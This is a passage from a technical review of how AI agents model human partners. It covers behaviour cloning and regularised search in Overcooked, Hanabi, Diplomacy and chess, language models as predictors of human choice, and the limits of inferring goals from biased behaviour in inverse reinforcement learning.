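### Cross-play with other programs

Simmons and colleagues compared their method with three others, adapted to the split controls. These were fictitious co-play (FCP), population-based training (in which each agent practises with 45 others) and joint training (in which two agents learn together from scratch). The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them with new simulated partners of all four kinds:

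| Training method | Score with partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 267 | +63 |
| Population-based training | 278 | 243 | −35 |
| FCP | 280 | 233 | −48 |
| Joint training | 243 | 223 | −20 |

Every agent scored worst with the constrained partners, so the rise of 63 points is weaker evidence of unusual robustness than it seems. Simmons and colleagues point out that an agent that starts from the hardest pool can improve more easily elsewhere. The same pool also lowers the other agents' scores with unfamiliar partners. The published differences imply that, without it, scores would fall by about 10 points instead of 35 for population-based training, and by about 22 instead of 48 for FCP.

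A fairer test uses only partners of kinds that neither agent trained with. In this test, the agents trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points less than those from population-based training and 4.0 more than those from FCP, but neither difference was statistically significant. They scored 27.5 points more than agents from joint training. Training with slow and short-sighted partners therefore did not measurably lower the agents' scores with competent ones, but it gave them no clear advantage over agents from the two strongest alternative methods.

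The agents trained with constrained partners did not significantly outscore the agents from population-based training, even when playing with new partners of the kind they had trained with. Their lead was 10.5 points, with a 95% interval from −7.1 to 30.5. If people do resemble the constrained partners, the benefit of training with such partners may be modest.

The constrained partners varied widely. Each agent's average score had a standard deviation of over 100 points across these partners, compared with 7 to 29 points in the other pools. But the built-in delays cover narrow ranges, and each partner learned separately under difficult conditions, so some of this variation may come from uneven learning rather than differences in reaction time or eyesight.

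Simmons and colleagues have designed a study with 100 people to test whether the method helps human partners. Each participant will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of the four kinds of agent, and 20 more alone. The researchers will count their hypothesis as supported only if the agent trained with constrained partners beats all three other agents. They will also test whether the cross-play ranking holds with people. They describe the study as scheduled in the paper, and no results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

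### Limits on attention, memory and planning

The constrained partners perceive and act slowly, but the researchers did not match the partners' attention or memory to human capacity. The filter blurs the same three measurements throughout the flight, whereas a person might ignore sideways drift at first and watch it closely near the ground.

The economist Xavier Gabaix models this kind of selective attention. In his model, a decision-maker attends to a few variables, chosen by how much they vary, how much they affect the decision and how much effort they take to follow. The decision-maker assumes default values for the rest. Lieder and Griffiths report that the model matches how people gather information and predicts their choices better than expected utility theory does.

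The effort of paying attention can also lead people to choose an option more often when another is added. The Boltzmann model rules this out, because under its formula an extra option can only lower the shares of the others. Suppose a builder can choose tower A, worth 20 points on any table, or tower B, worth 22 points on an uneven table and nothing on a level one. The two kinds of table are equally likely, and checking the table takes effort equivalent to 3 points. Checking would gain only 1 point on average, so the builder always builds A without checking. If the builder can also choose tower C, worth 50 points on a level table and nothing on an uneven one, checking becomes worthwhile. The builder then chooses C on level tables and B on uneven ones, so B's share rises from zero to one half. Lieder and Griffiths cite theoretical work that explains such increases through limited attention.

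Bates and colleagues treat a person's recollection as a message with limited capacity. Someone with a low capacity remembers only that a picture showed a boy eating an apple, without the fine details that someone with a high capacity would remember. They extend the idea to policies. For example, a chess player cannot store the best move for every position, but can remember to control the centre of the board. In their commentary, they do not test such a compressed policy against records of human play.

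Planning also takes effort. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains that engineers can treat each step of thinking as an action in a Markov decision process, so the model covers when to stop planning as well as what to do. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores both people and algorithms by the reward their plans earn minus a penalty for the computation used to make them.

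In Overcooked, a soup takes 20 steps to cook, so a cook who looks only ten steps ahead sees no reward in filling an empty pot. This cook will neglect the pot every time, while a Boltzmann cook would neglect it only occasionally. If a cook must look 30 steps ahead to foresee the 20 points for serving the soup, planning that far is worthwhile when each step takes half a point of effort, but not when it takes a whole point. An AI partner that expects the cook to stop planning too early can fill the pot itself.

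## Models learned from human behaviour

A simulated partner can also be a network trained on records of what people did. The designer then needs no theory of human error and doesn't have to choose limits for the partner's eyesight or planning. However, the network learns only about situations in the records, and an agent that trains with it can easily lead it into situations they don't cover.

### Behaviour cloning in Overcooked

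Carroll and colleagues recruited online workers to play Overcooked in pairs. They discarded games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, so the data leave out the weakest play. This left between 12 and 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 time steps long. They used half of these games to train the clone that their agent would practise with, and the other half to train a separate human proxy for testing.

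Behaviour cloning treats each recorded moment as a classification problem. The network receives the situation s and assigns a probability to each of the six actions. Training adjusts it to maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where D is the set of recorded situations and the actions people took in them. Because they had so few games, Carroll and colleagues used a small network and gave it 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion, instead of the whole kitchen. The clones sometimes repeated one action forever, for example walking into each other. A hand-written rule therefore made a clone act at random once it had stood in one place for three time steps.

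The agent then trained by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. If it met a competent clone from the start, it tended to stand back and let the clone earn the points. Carroll and colleagues got better results by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copies with the clone. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

They compared the agent trained with the clone with two others, one trained by self-play and one trained in a small population of agents. Sixty online workers each played the joint task in all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone outscored both others in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Over all layouts, its lead was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

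These figures leave out 41 games. Some were broken recordings, and in others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out how it would react. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative games back, the lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). A household robot would probably meet people who test it this way, so the analysis that includes these games may be more realistic.

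The lead was also smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, these agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to move. The proxy could not adapt, so it made self-play look worse than it was. Because the clone could not adapt either, the agent trained with it never learned to take advantage of a partner who does.

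### When play leaves the records

A clone makes small errors, and some of them lead to situations that no recorded player was in. Its predictions there may be little better than guesses, which can take it still further from familiar play. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each step, it has only a 2% chance of never straying over a game of 400 steps (0.99 to the power 400). Even at 0.1% per step, that chance is only 67%.

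Such errors do severe damage in Hanabi, because a team that makes three mistakes loses all its points. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones of players from an online community on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. When the clones played with copies of themselves, the two trained on two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the two trained on three-player games did so in 76% and 66%. The lowest score in the 1,221 three-player human games that the researchers published was 14.

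Training an agent against a clone adds to the problem, because the agent learns whatever earns points with that particular network. It may learn to give a hint that no person would understand but that happens to make the clone play the right card. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found signs of this in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. Their Hanabi clone averaged 19.7 points with a copy of itself. An agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23.2 with it, which they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner. The same agent averaged 21.2 with expert human players.

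A model that seems accurate can also fail when the agent relies on it too literally. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the clone as its model of the partner, then paired it with the proxy. Although the two networks had learned from different halves of the same set of games, the program often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. It did well when it planned using the proxy itself as the model. The planner treated each prediction as certain, so it could not allow for small differences between the model and the partner.

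One remedy, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is to record people playing with the trained agent, retrain the clone on those games and repeat. Each round requires new sessions with people. Other researchers reduce the need for data by adding assumptions about what people are trying to do.

### Starting from good play

A network usually starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming, before any training, that people act at random. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume instead that people are closer to optimal than to random. They train an agent by self-play in many kitchen layouts, copy its weights into the human model and continue training on recorded human behaviour. The human model can make soup before it is trained on the recordings, so it only has to learn from them how people differ from a near-perfect cook.

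Yang and colleagues tested the idea entirely in simulation. A simulated human, with settings partly fitted to real players, supplied one game in each of 40 layouts, and half of these games served as training data. The networks received the full state of the kitchen instead of hand-picked features. In five new layouts, a clone that started from random weights delivered no soups when paired with itself. Clones that started from the self-play weights delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to the simulated human's.

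Yet both kinds of clone predicted the simulated human's actions about equally well. As in Laidlaw and Dragan's tests, waiting distorted the comparison. Waiting takes up about 55% of time steps, and the clone with random starting weights gained much of its apparent accuracy by overestimating the probability of waiting.

In the joint task, agents trained against the improved clones earned the highest scores with the simulated human partner in almost all of the five layouts, though sometimes by slim margins. An agent trained against the ordinary clone did worse than one trained by self-play, so training with a poor model learned from human data can be worse than using no human data.

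Assuming near-optimal behaviour helps least when people reliably choose something else. Suppose the prior in the tower task carries the weight of ten builders who all chose the unstable tower, which is better on average. After 20 real builders, 15 of whom choose the stable tower, the model gives the next builder a 15 in 30 chance of choosing the stable tower. An evenly split prior of the same weight would give 20 in 30, which is closer to the true 75%. The two forecasts converge with enough data, but the prior is meant to help when there is little data.

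### A penalty for leaving human play

Another approach leaves the clone as it is and lets a program look ahead for better moves, with a penalty for departing from what the clone would do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, score a policy π by

$$U(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here τ is the cloned policy, Q(a) is the return that the search expects from action a, and λ is the penalty weight. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ortega and Braun used as the price of deliberation. The clone now takes the place of their default probabilities, so the same calculation gives the best policy:

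$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with the policy cloned from human behaviour as the prior and 1/λ as the rationality coefficient. The resulting policy stays close to the clone when λ is large and shifts towards higher-reward actions as λ decreases.

In the tower task, suppose the clone has learned that 75% of people build the stable tower, and search values the stable tower at 20 points and the unstable one at 21. With λ = 10, the policy builds the unstable tower 27% of the time, close to the clone's 25%. With λ = 1 this rises to 48%, and with λ = 0.1 the policy almost always builds it. Lowering λ earns more points on average but predicts real builders less well. Search can improve the predictions only when the clone has missed something that people see, such as a threat several moves ahead.

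Jacob and colleagues applied the method to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies around Europe and need one another's support to advance. They used the version in which players can communicate only through their moves. Everyone moves at once, so the value of a move depends on what the others do. The program therefore samples moves for all the players many times. After each round of sampling, it updates Q(a), the average payoff of move a against the moves sampled so far, and recalculates each player's policy with the penalty included.

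The results came from recorded human games and matches against other programs, not from live play with people:

- With λ = 0.1, the program predicted people's orders as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the clone.
- With λ = 0.001, it predicted people less accurately than the clone, but it was about 6% more accurate than a search with no penalty and scored about 5% more.

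Playing a little like people thus made the program stronger as well as more predictable. In a game where players depend on each other's support, a move that would be excellent among perfect players can be poor among players who behave like people.

### Chess models and the skill of a clone

Chess gives a clearer view of how strong a clone is compared with the people it imitates. Maia, the engine that served as the weak partner in Hamade and colleagues' team games, was originally a set of separate networks. Each had learned from about ten million online games between players in a narrow band of skill ratings. Jacob and colleagues measured how often three of these networks predicted the exact move that a person chose, first alone and then with a short search held near the network's own policy:

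| Players' rating | Maia alone | Maia with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% |

The search improved predictions most for the strongest players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. It also helped each network predict players rated higher than those it had learned from. With suitable settings, the version with search won more than 85% of its games against the plain network and predicted people better.

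The weakest version of Maia appeared to play better than the people it copied. Individual players make different mistakes, and a network trained on all their games learns the moves they have in common. The strongest version appeared to play worse than the people it copied, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. An agent that treats such a clone as a typical partner may therefore overestimate beginners and underestimate experts.

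Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one in *Maia-2* that takes the players' skill levels as an input, so its predictions can change smoothly as a player improves. Like the accuracy figures above, this work concerns predicting moves, not joint play.

### Modelling a range of partners

The penalty weight can also represent differences between people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats each value of this weight, λ, as a type of player. When the paper's program, Diplodocus, plans a move, it repeatedly draws a type for every player, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1. High-weight types follow human habits closely, and low-weight types pursue reward. The program itself plays with a weight of 0.0001 after the opening, so it allows for human errors by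 the other players without copying them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with people in a 200-game tournament. Sixty-two people took part, and every game had six of them and one program whose identity they did not know. An equal split would give each player 14.3% of the points. The table shows the average share for each program and its place among the 43 participants who played at least five games:

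| Program | Share of points | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

With standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, the tournament shows clearly that human data helped, but not that the range of types was better than a plain best response. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so this is evidence about temporary alliances more than about teamwork.

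Hu and colleagues brought the method to Hanabi, where everyone shares the score. They began with a clone trained on about 235,000 games from a popular board-game website and built their agent in three steps:

1. They generated 250,000 games by running a search held near the clone with average penalty weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10, then trained a new network to imitate these games. The network takes the weight as an input. It averages 21.8 points with itself at a weight of 10 and 22.7 at a weight of 1.
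2. They trained a best response to this adjustable partner, with a small penalty of its own.
3. During play, the agent runs a further search held near the best response, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar situations.

The penalty in the second step acts as a tie-breaker. The agent picks the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where λ is 0.1. If the clone would give one hint 40% of the time and another 1% of the time, the agent will choose the rarer hint only if it is worth at least 0.37 points more, so a training quirk worth 0.05 points can no longer produce a hint that baffles people.

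In the first of two experiments with people, 56 players of varying skill each played one game with each of three partners they had never met. They averaged 14.5 points with a human expert, 16.7 with an ordinary best response to the clone and 17.2 with the new agent. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance, and the agents' lead over the human experts is also uncertain. Players who described themselves as experts did better with human experts (23.1) than with the new agent (19.3), probably because the experts shared conventions that are rare in the clone's training data.

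In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response (p = .097), and achieved a perfect score in 32% and 23% of games (p = .058). Both differences favour the new agent, but neither is significant at the 5% level. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so any benefit could have come from just one of them.

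A generative model can also create a range of partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a network to summarise a partner's style as a short list of numbers and to reproduce play from that list. Changing the numbers produces new partners, including ones between the styles in the data. The network can learn from people or from simulated agents. With only a few human games, the method can concentrate on styles like those in the games. Liang and colleagues tested the resulting agents with real people in Overcooked and report better teamwork whether the partner model had learned from simulated or human play.

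### Good predictors and good partners

Dizdarević and colleagues compared prediction and teamwork in the same game. To make their Hanabi clones reliable enough to serve as human proxies, they first trained each clone further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from its original policy. The share of games that ended in zero fell below 0.4% for every proxy, but the two-player versions' accuracy at predicting people's actions fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63%.

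Their penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from Jacob and colleagues' objective. It averages over the clone's actions, so it heavily penalises a proxy that almost never takes an action people often take. Jacob and colleagues' version penalises the program for taking actions that people rarely take. The exponential solution applies only to that version, though Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little in practice.

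The proxies give hints about as often as the people in the records, and they work well with the original clones. But Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in games with people.

The researchers then gave other agents a much smaller set of 1,858 two-player games to learn from. They measured each agent's score with the proxies and its prediction loss on unseen human games, where lower is better:

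| Agent | Human games used | Score with proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | about 100,000 | 22.6 | 5.00 |

The behavioural clone predicted human play best but was the worst partner, because a few serious mistakes can lose everything in a game yet barely affect the clone's average accuracy. It was still useful as a training partner for the best responses, which predicted people badly because they had learned to complement human play rather than reproduce it.

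The results in the table also depend heavily on the amount of data. With 1,858 games, the best response did worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human games, but with about 100,000 it did better. The result with the larger dataset probably overstates how well the method works, because the proxies were developed from clones trained on the same collection of games.

### Language models and broad models of choice

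Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so a designer might use one as a human model without collecting new data. Dizdarević and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, as a Hanabi partner with no training in the game. With two-player proxies it averaged 5.4 points, or 9.9 when the prompt described the conventions the human players used. With three-player proxies it averaged 14.6, slightly more than any agent trained on the small dataset. Each test used only 100 games, and the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

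General knowledge about people does not guarantee accurate predictions of their choices. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of people's choices between gambles. The models overestimated how often people picked the option with the higher average payoff. A robot that relied on such a prediction could reach for the wrong cup, as Kwon and colleagues' Boltzmann robot did.

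The same study found that the models and people draw similar conclusions about why someone made a choice, since people also tend to assume that others are rational. A model's explanations of a person's choices can therefore seem perceptive even when its predictions of those choices are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested prediction and interpretation, but not joint tasks. The models they used date from 2024, so a designer would need to repeat the test on a current model before assuming that it does or does not behave the same way.

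The obvious correction is to train models on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They converted 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and fine-tuned a version of the Llama language model, which they called Centaur, to predict each choice. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It could also predict choices after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story or an extra option.

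*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) disputes the broader claim that Centaur models human cognition. One of its examples is short-term memory, where Centaur can repeat far longer strings of digits than any ordinary person. Accurate predictions on the original experiments therefore do not show that the model has human limits. A robot that used Centaur to predict its human teammate might overestimate the person's memory and read out a long list of instructions only once.

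Binz and colleagues present Centaur partly as a tool for finding better theories, because researchers can learn what a simpler model lacks from the choices that Centaur predicts and the simpler model misses. That use does not require the network to think as people do. Using Centaur to model a robot's human partner is more demanding, since the robot's actions would keep creating situations that none of the 160 experiments contained.

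## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the bias

A network such as Centaur can predict a choice without any account of the goal behind it. An agent that also needs to know the goal must infer the reasons for an action, and more than one set of reasons usually fits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident play, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are opposites here, but each leads to the same call when combined with the corresponding belief.

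### Opposite goals, identical actions

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, π = p(R), and contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An agent that knows π perfectly can predict what the person will do in every situation, but it still has to work out which part of π comes from R and which from p.

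Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives will always fit. Less artificial planners fit too. Take any pair (p, R) that produces π, and define the opposite planner −p as the one that flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would:

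$$(-p)(R)=p(-R)$$

Give this planner the opposite reward function, and the two signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose a builder always chooses the stable tower. One explanation is that the builder values the stable tower at 1 and the unstable tower at 0, and picks the higher value. Another is that the builder values the stable tower at −1 and the unstable tower at 0, and picks the lower value. A robot that accepted the second explanation and acted on the builder's goals would try to prevent the stable tower.

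Watching the builder in more situations does not show which explanation is right, because both make the same prediction in every situation. More observation does help with some familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a perfect planner may reveal little about its reward in one environment, but an observer can learn more by watching it in others. The hidden-reward lemma behind HSP also shows that for any behaviour there is a reward that fits it, but it keeps the planner fixed, while Armstrong and Mindermann let both the planner and the reward vary.

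Not knowing the reward function can lead to large losses. One result shows that, whatever policy an agent follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, and does not know which is which. Choosing wrongly loses 2 points compared with choosing correctly. Tossing a coin lowers the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected loss.

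### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Adding a short piece of code that flips both signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and vice versa. The shortest programs for the two pairs can therefore differ in length only by about the size of that code, so simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer the true goal to its opposite.

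Preferring simpler explanations also favours some that few people would accept. In one, the builder wants nothing and simply acts as they do. In another, the builder's only goal is to perform exactly the actions they perform. Programs for these explanations need little more than a description of the policy. Applying p to R is a short step that produces the policy from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. These empty explanations are therefore always close to the simplest available.

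Both arguments depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find sensible is much more complex than the empty ones. For instance, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture may be wrong, because human behaviour is itself very complex, and the shortest way to generate it might well involve real goals and real biases. The sensible explanation would then be as simple as any other. But the version with both signs flipped would still be nearly as simple, so the main problem would remain.

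People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An agent needs such assumptions too. For example, a designer who fits CPT to tower builders assumes from the start that the builders want points.

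### What a change of payoffs can reveal

Once a designer has a few possible models, new choices can help distinguish between some of them. Suppose one builder uses the entropic objective with a coefficient of 0.005, and another considers only the average of the worst half of outcomes (CVaR with q = 0.5). The entropic builder values the unstable tower at 17.0 points and the worst-half builder values it at 0, so both choose the stable tower, which is worth 20.

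Now cut every payoff to a tenth. The stable tower pays 2 points and the unstable one 10.5, still with a 20% chance. The entropic builder values the unstable tower at

$$-\frac{1}{0.005}\log\left(0.8+0.2\,e^{-0.005\times 10.5}\right)\approx 2.06$$

and switches to it. The tower still falls in all of the worst half of cases, so the worst-half builder still values it at 0 and stays with the stable tower.

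A single choice would be enough to tell the two builders apart only if people never made mistakes. If both builders choose by the Boltzmann formula with θ = 1, then at the lower payoffs the entropic builder picks the unstable tower 51% of the time and the worst-half builder picks it 12% of the time. An observer would therefore need to see repeated choices.

Two more builders show what the test misses. One follows CPT with a reference point of zero, γ = 0.61 and an exponent of 0.7. The other maximises expected points but wrongly believes that the unstable tower stands only 14.7% of the time. Ignoring slips, the four builders choose as follows:

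| Builder | 20 or 105 points | 2 or 10.5 points | 20 or 200 points | 20 or 105, after hearing the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, η = 0.005 | stable | unstable | unstable | stable |
| Worst half of outcomes | stable | stable | stable | stable |
| CPT, exponent 0.7 | stable | stable | unstable | stable |
| Expected points, mistaken odds | stable | stable | unstable | unstable |

Cutting the payoffs singles out the entropic builder, and raising the prize to 200 points singles out the worst-half builder. But no change to the points can separate the other two. A CPT builder takes a prize of x points over a sure s points when w⁺(0.2)x^α > s^α, where α is the exponent. Taking the αth root of both sides gives

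$$w^+(0.2)^{1/\alpha}\,x>s$$

Someone would follow this rule if they maximised expected points and believed the chance of winning was w⁺(0.2)^{1/α}, which is 14.7% with these parameters. Telling both builders the true odds distinguishes them, provided they believe what they hear.

Changing the payoffs also fails to separate some versions of the same model. A builder who averages the worst 40% of outcomes would make the same choices as the worst-half builder in every column. To tell them apart, the designer has to change the odds. If the 105-point tower stood 60% of the time, the worst-half builder would value it at 21 points and build it, while the worst-40% builder would still value it at 0. Each of the four builders also has an opposite who dislikes points, picks the worst option by that standard, and so makes the same choices in every column.

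### How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred goal

Designers usually rule out the opposite builder by assuming that people roughly pursue their goals. Their models will still be wrong in some details. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) provides a way to work out which errors are harmless. A wrong model is harmless if the person behaves as it would predict for a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Assuming the wrong rationality coefficient passes this test. If the person has θ = 0.5 and the robot assumes θ = 1, the robot infers rewards half their true size but in the right order. Ignoring risk aversion fails the test, because a robot with a Boltzmann model can match what most builders do only by ranking the two towers in the wrong order.

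Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how the size of the error in a human model affects the size of the error in the inferred reward. They first show that, in tasks with continuous actions, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very wrong reward. Their example is a person who follows the Boltzmann model unless the reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more likely to choose an action from one very narrow band. If the only recorded action falls in that band, it is strong evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but a robot using the Boltzmann model will miss this.

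This person is contrived, because the bias affects exactly the action that the robot happened to record. Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has started to become less attractive must not become more attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

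$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

where π* is the person's true policy, π̃ is the robot's model of it, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better human model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error.

The limit can be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence using the gap between the person's discount factor and the model's. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, their formula gives 800. A divergence of that size would mean the model assigned almost no probability to the person's actions.

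In the researchers' simulations, errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the model of the person was nearly right. They also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who were trying to reach a landing pad whose position the robot did not know. People handled gravity badly and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed skilled flying could misjudge where they were aiming. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers blended the skilled model with a clone, a model trained to imitate the ten people. However, the clone also served as the "true" person in this test, so the best model was right by construction, and a designer working with a new person would not have that model.

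Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, although there is rarely only one in practice, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. For example, rewards of 20 and 21 for the two towers are numerically close to 21 and 20, which reverse the preference, but far from 200 and 210, which preserve it. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

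The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that errors can stay small for some plausible biases, while Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee. The guarantee matters more for a robot that will act on the inferred reward without further checks.

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was able to choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they cannot properly evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they value the packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward.

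### A known bias can help

Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and compared robots given a correct model of the bias with robots that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The robots that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes ended up with a less accurate estimate of the person's reward function than they had before observing any behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann robot infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the larger one.

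A robot that knew the bias could learn more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In the tower example, a perfect maximiser builds the unstable tower whether it is better by 1 point or by 50. A Boltzmann builder with θ = 1 builds it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is better by 3, so the robot can estimate the size of the difference from how often the builder chooses that tower.

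In a simulated driving task, the robot had to work out which of four reward settings a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching them gave the robot about as much information as narrowing the four settings to two would.

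In small random environments, every type of bias Chan and colleagues tried, except their simplified version of prospect theory, had some setting that beat perfect rationality. A robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still usually did better than the Boltzmann robot. All these results come from simulated people with one bias each, while real people have several at once.

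In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the type of bias from demonstrations on several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues report that the method had only a very limited advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their neural network being more brittle than an exact planner. The theorem explains why some prior knowledge is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start with a noisily rational planner and then adjust it to fit the person's behaviour. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, and it makes the adjustments unlikely to lead to the opposite planner.

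### How people explain a risky choice

People face the same ambiguity when they watch each other, and they tend to attribute the behaviour to knowledge. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger tested this in *You must know something I don't*. They offered online participants a choice between a sure 3 tokens and guessing which of 2 to 80 boxes held 4 tokens. In two groups of about 40, participants first saw which box another bettor had picked. This bettor always took the risk, and these participants knew that the bettor had either seen inside the boxes or was guessing.

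Participants copied the bettor in 31% to 34% of choices and rarely picked a different risky box. A control group that chose before seeing the bettor's pick took the sure tokens 92% of the time. With 80 boxes, copying is worthwhile on average only if the observer is at least 75% sure that the bettor knows where the tokens are, so participants who copied at those odds were probably not just joining in with someone who enjoyed risk.

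A second experiment with 80 people supports this reading. When the bettor switched to the sure tokens partway through, participants also switched, taking the sure tokens in more than 95% of their remaining choices. They then rated it unlikely that the bettor had known anything.

The evidence is limited because the instructions had already suggested that the bettor might know the answer, and observers may be less generous outside a betting game. One of the main statistics is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured how far copying exceeded the rate expected by chance if everyone took a risky bet, and that chance rate falls from 50% with two boxes to about 1% with 80. The measure would therefore rise with the number of boxes even if people copied equally often. The researchers had also predicted that participants who saw the longest odds first would become suspicious earlier, but those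 participants did not report doing so.

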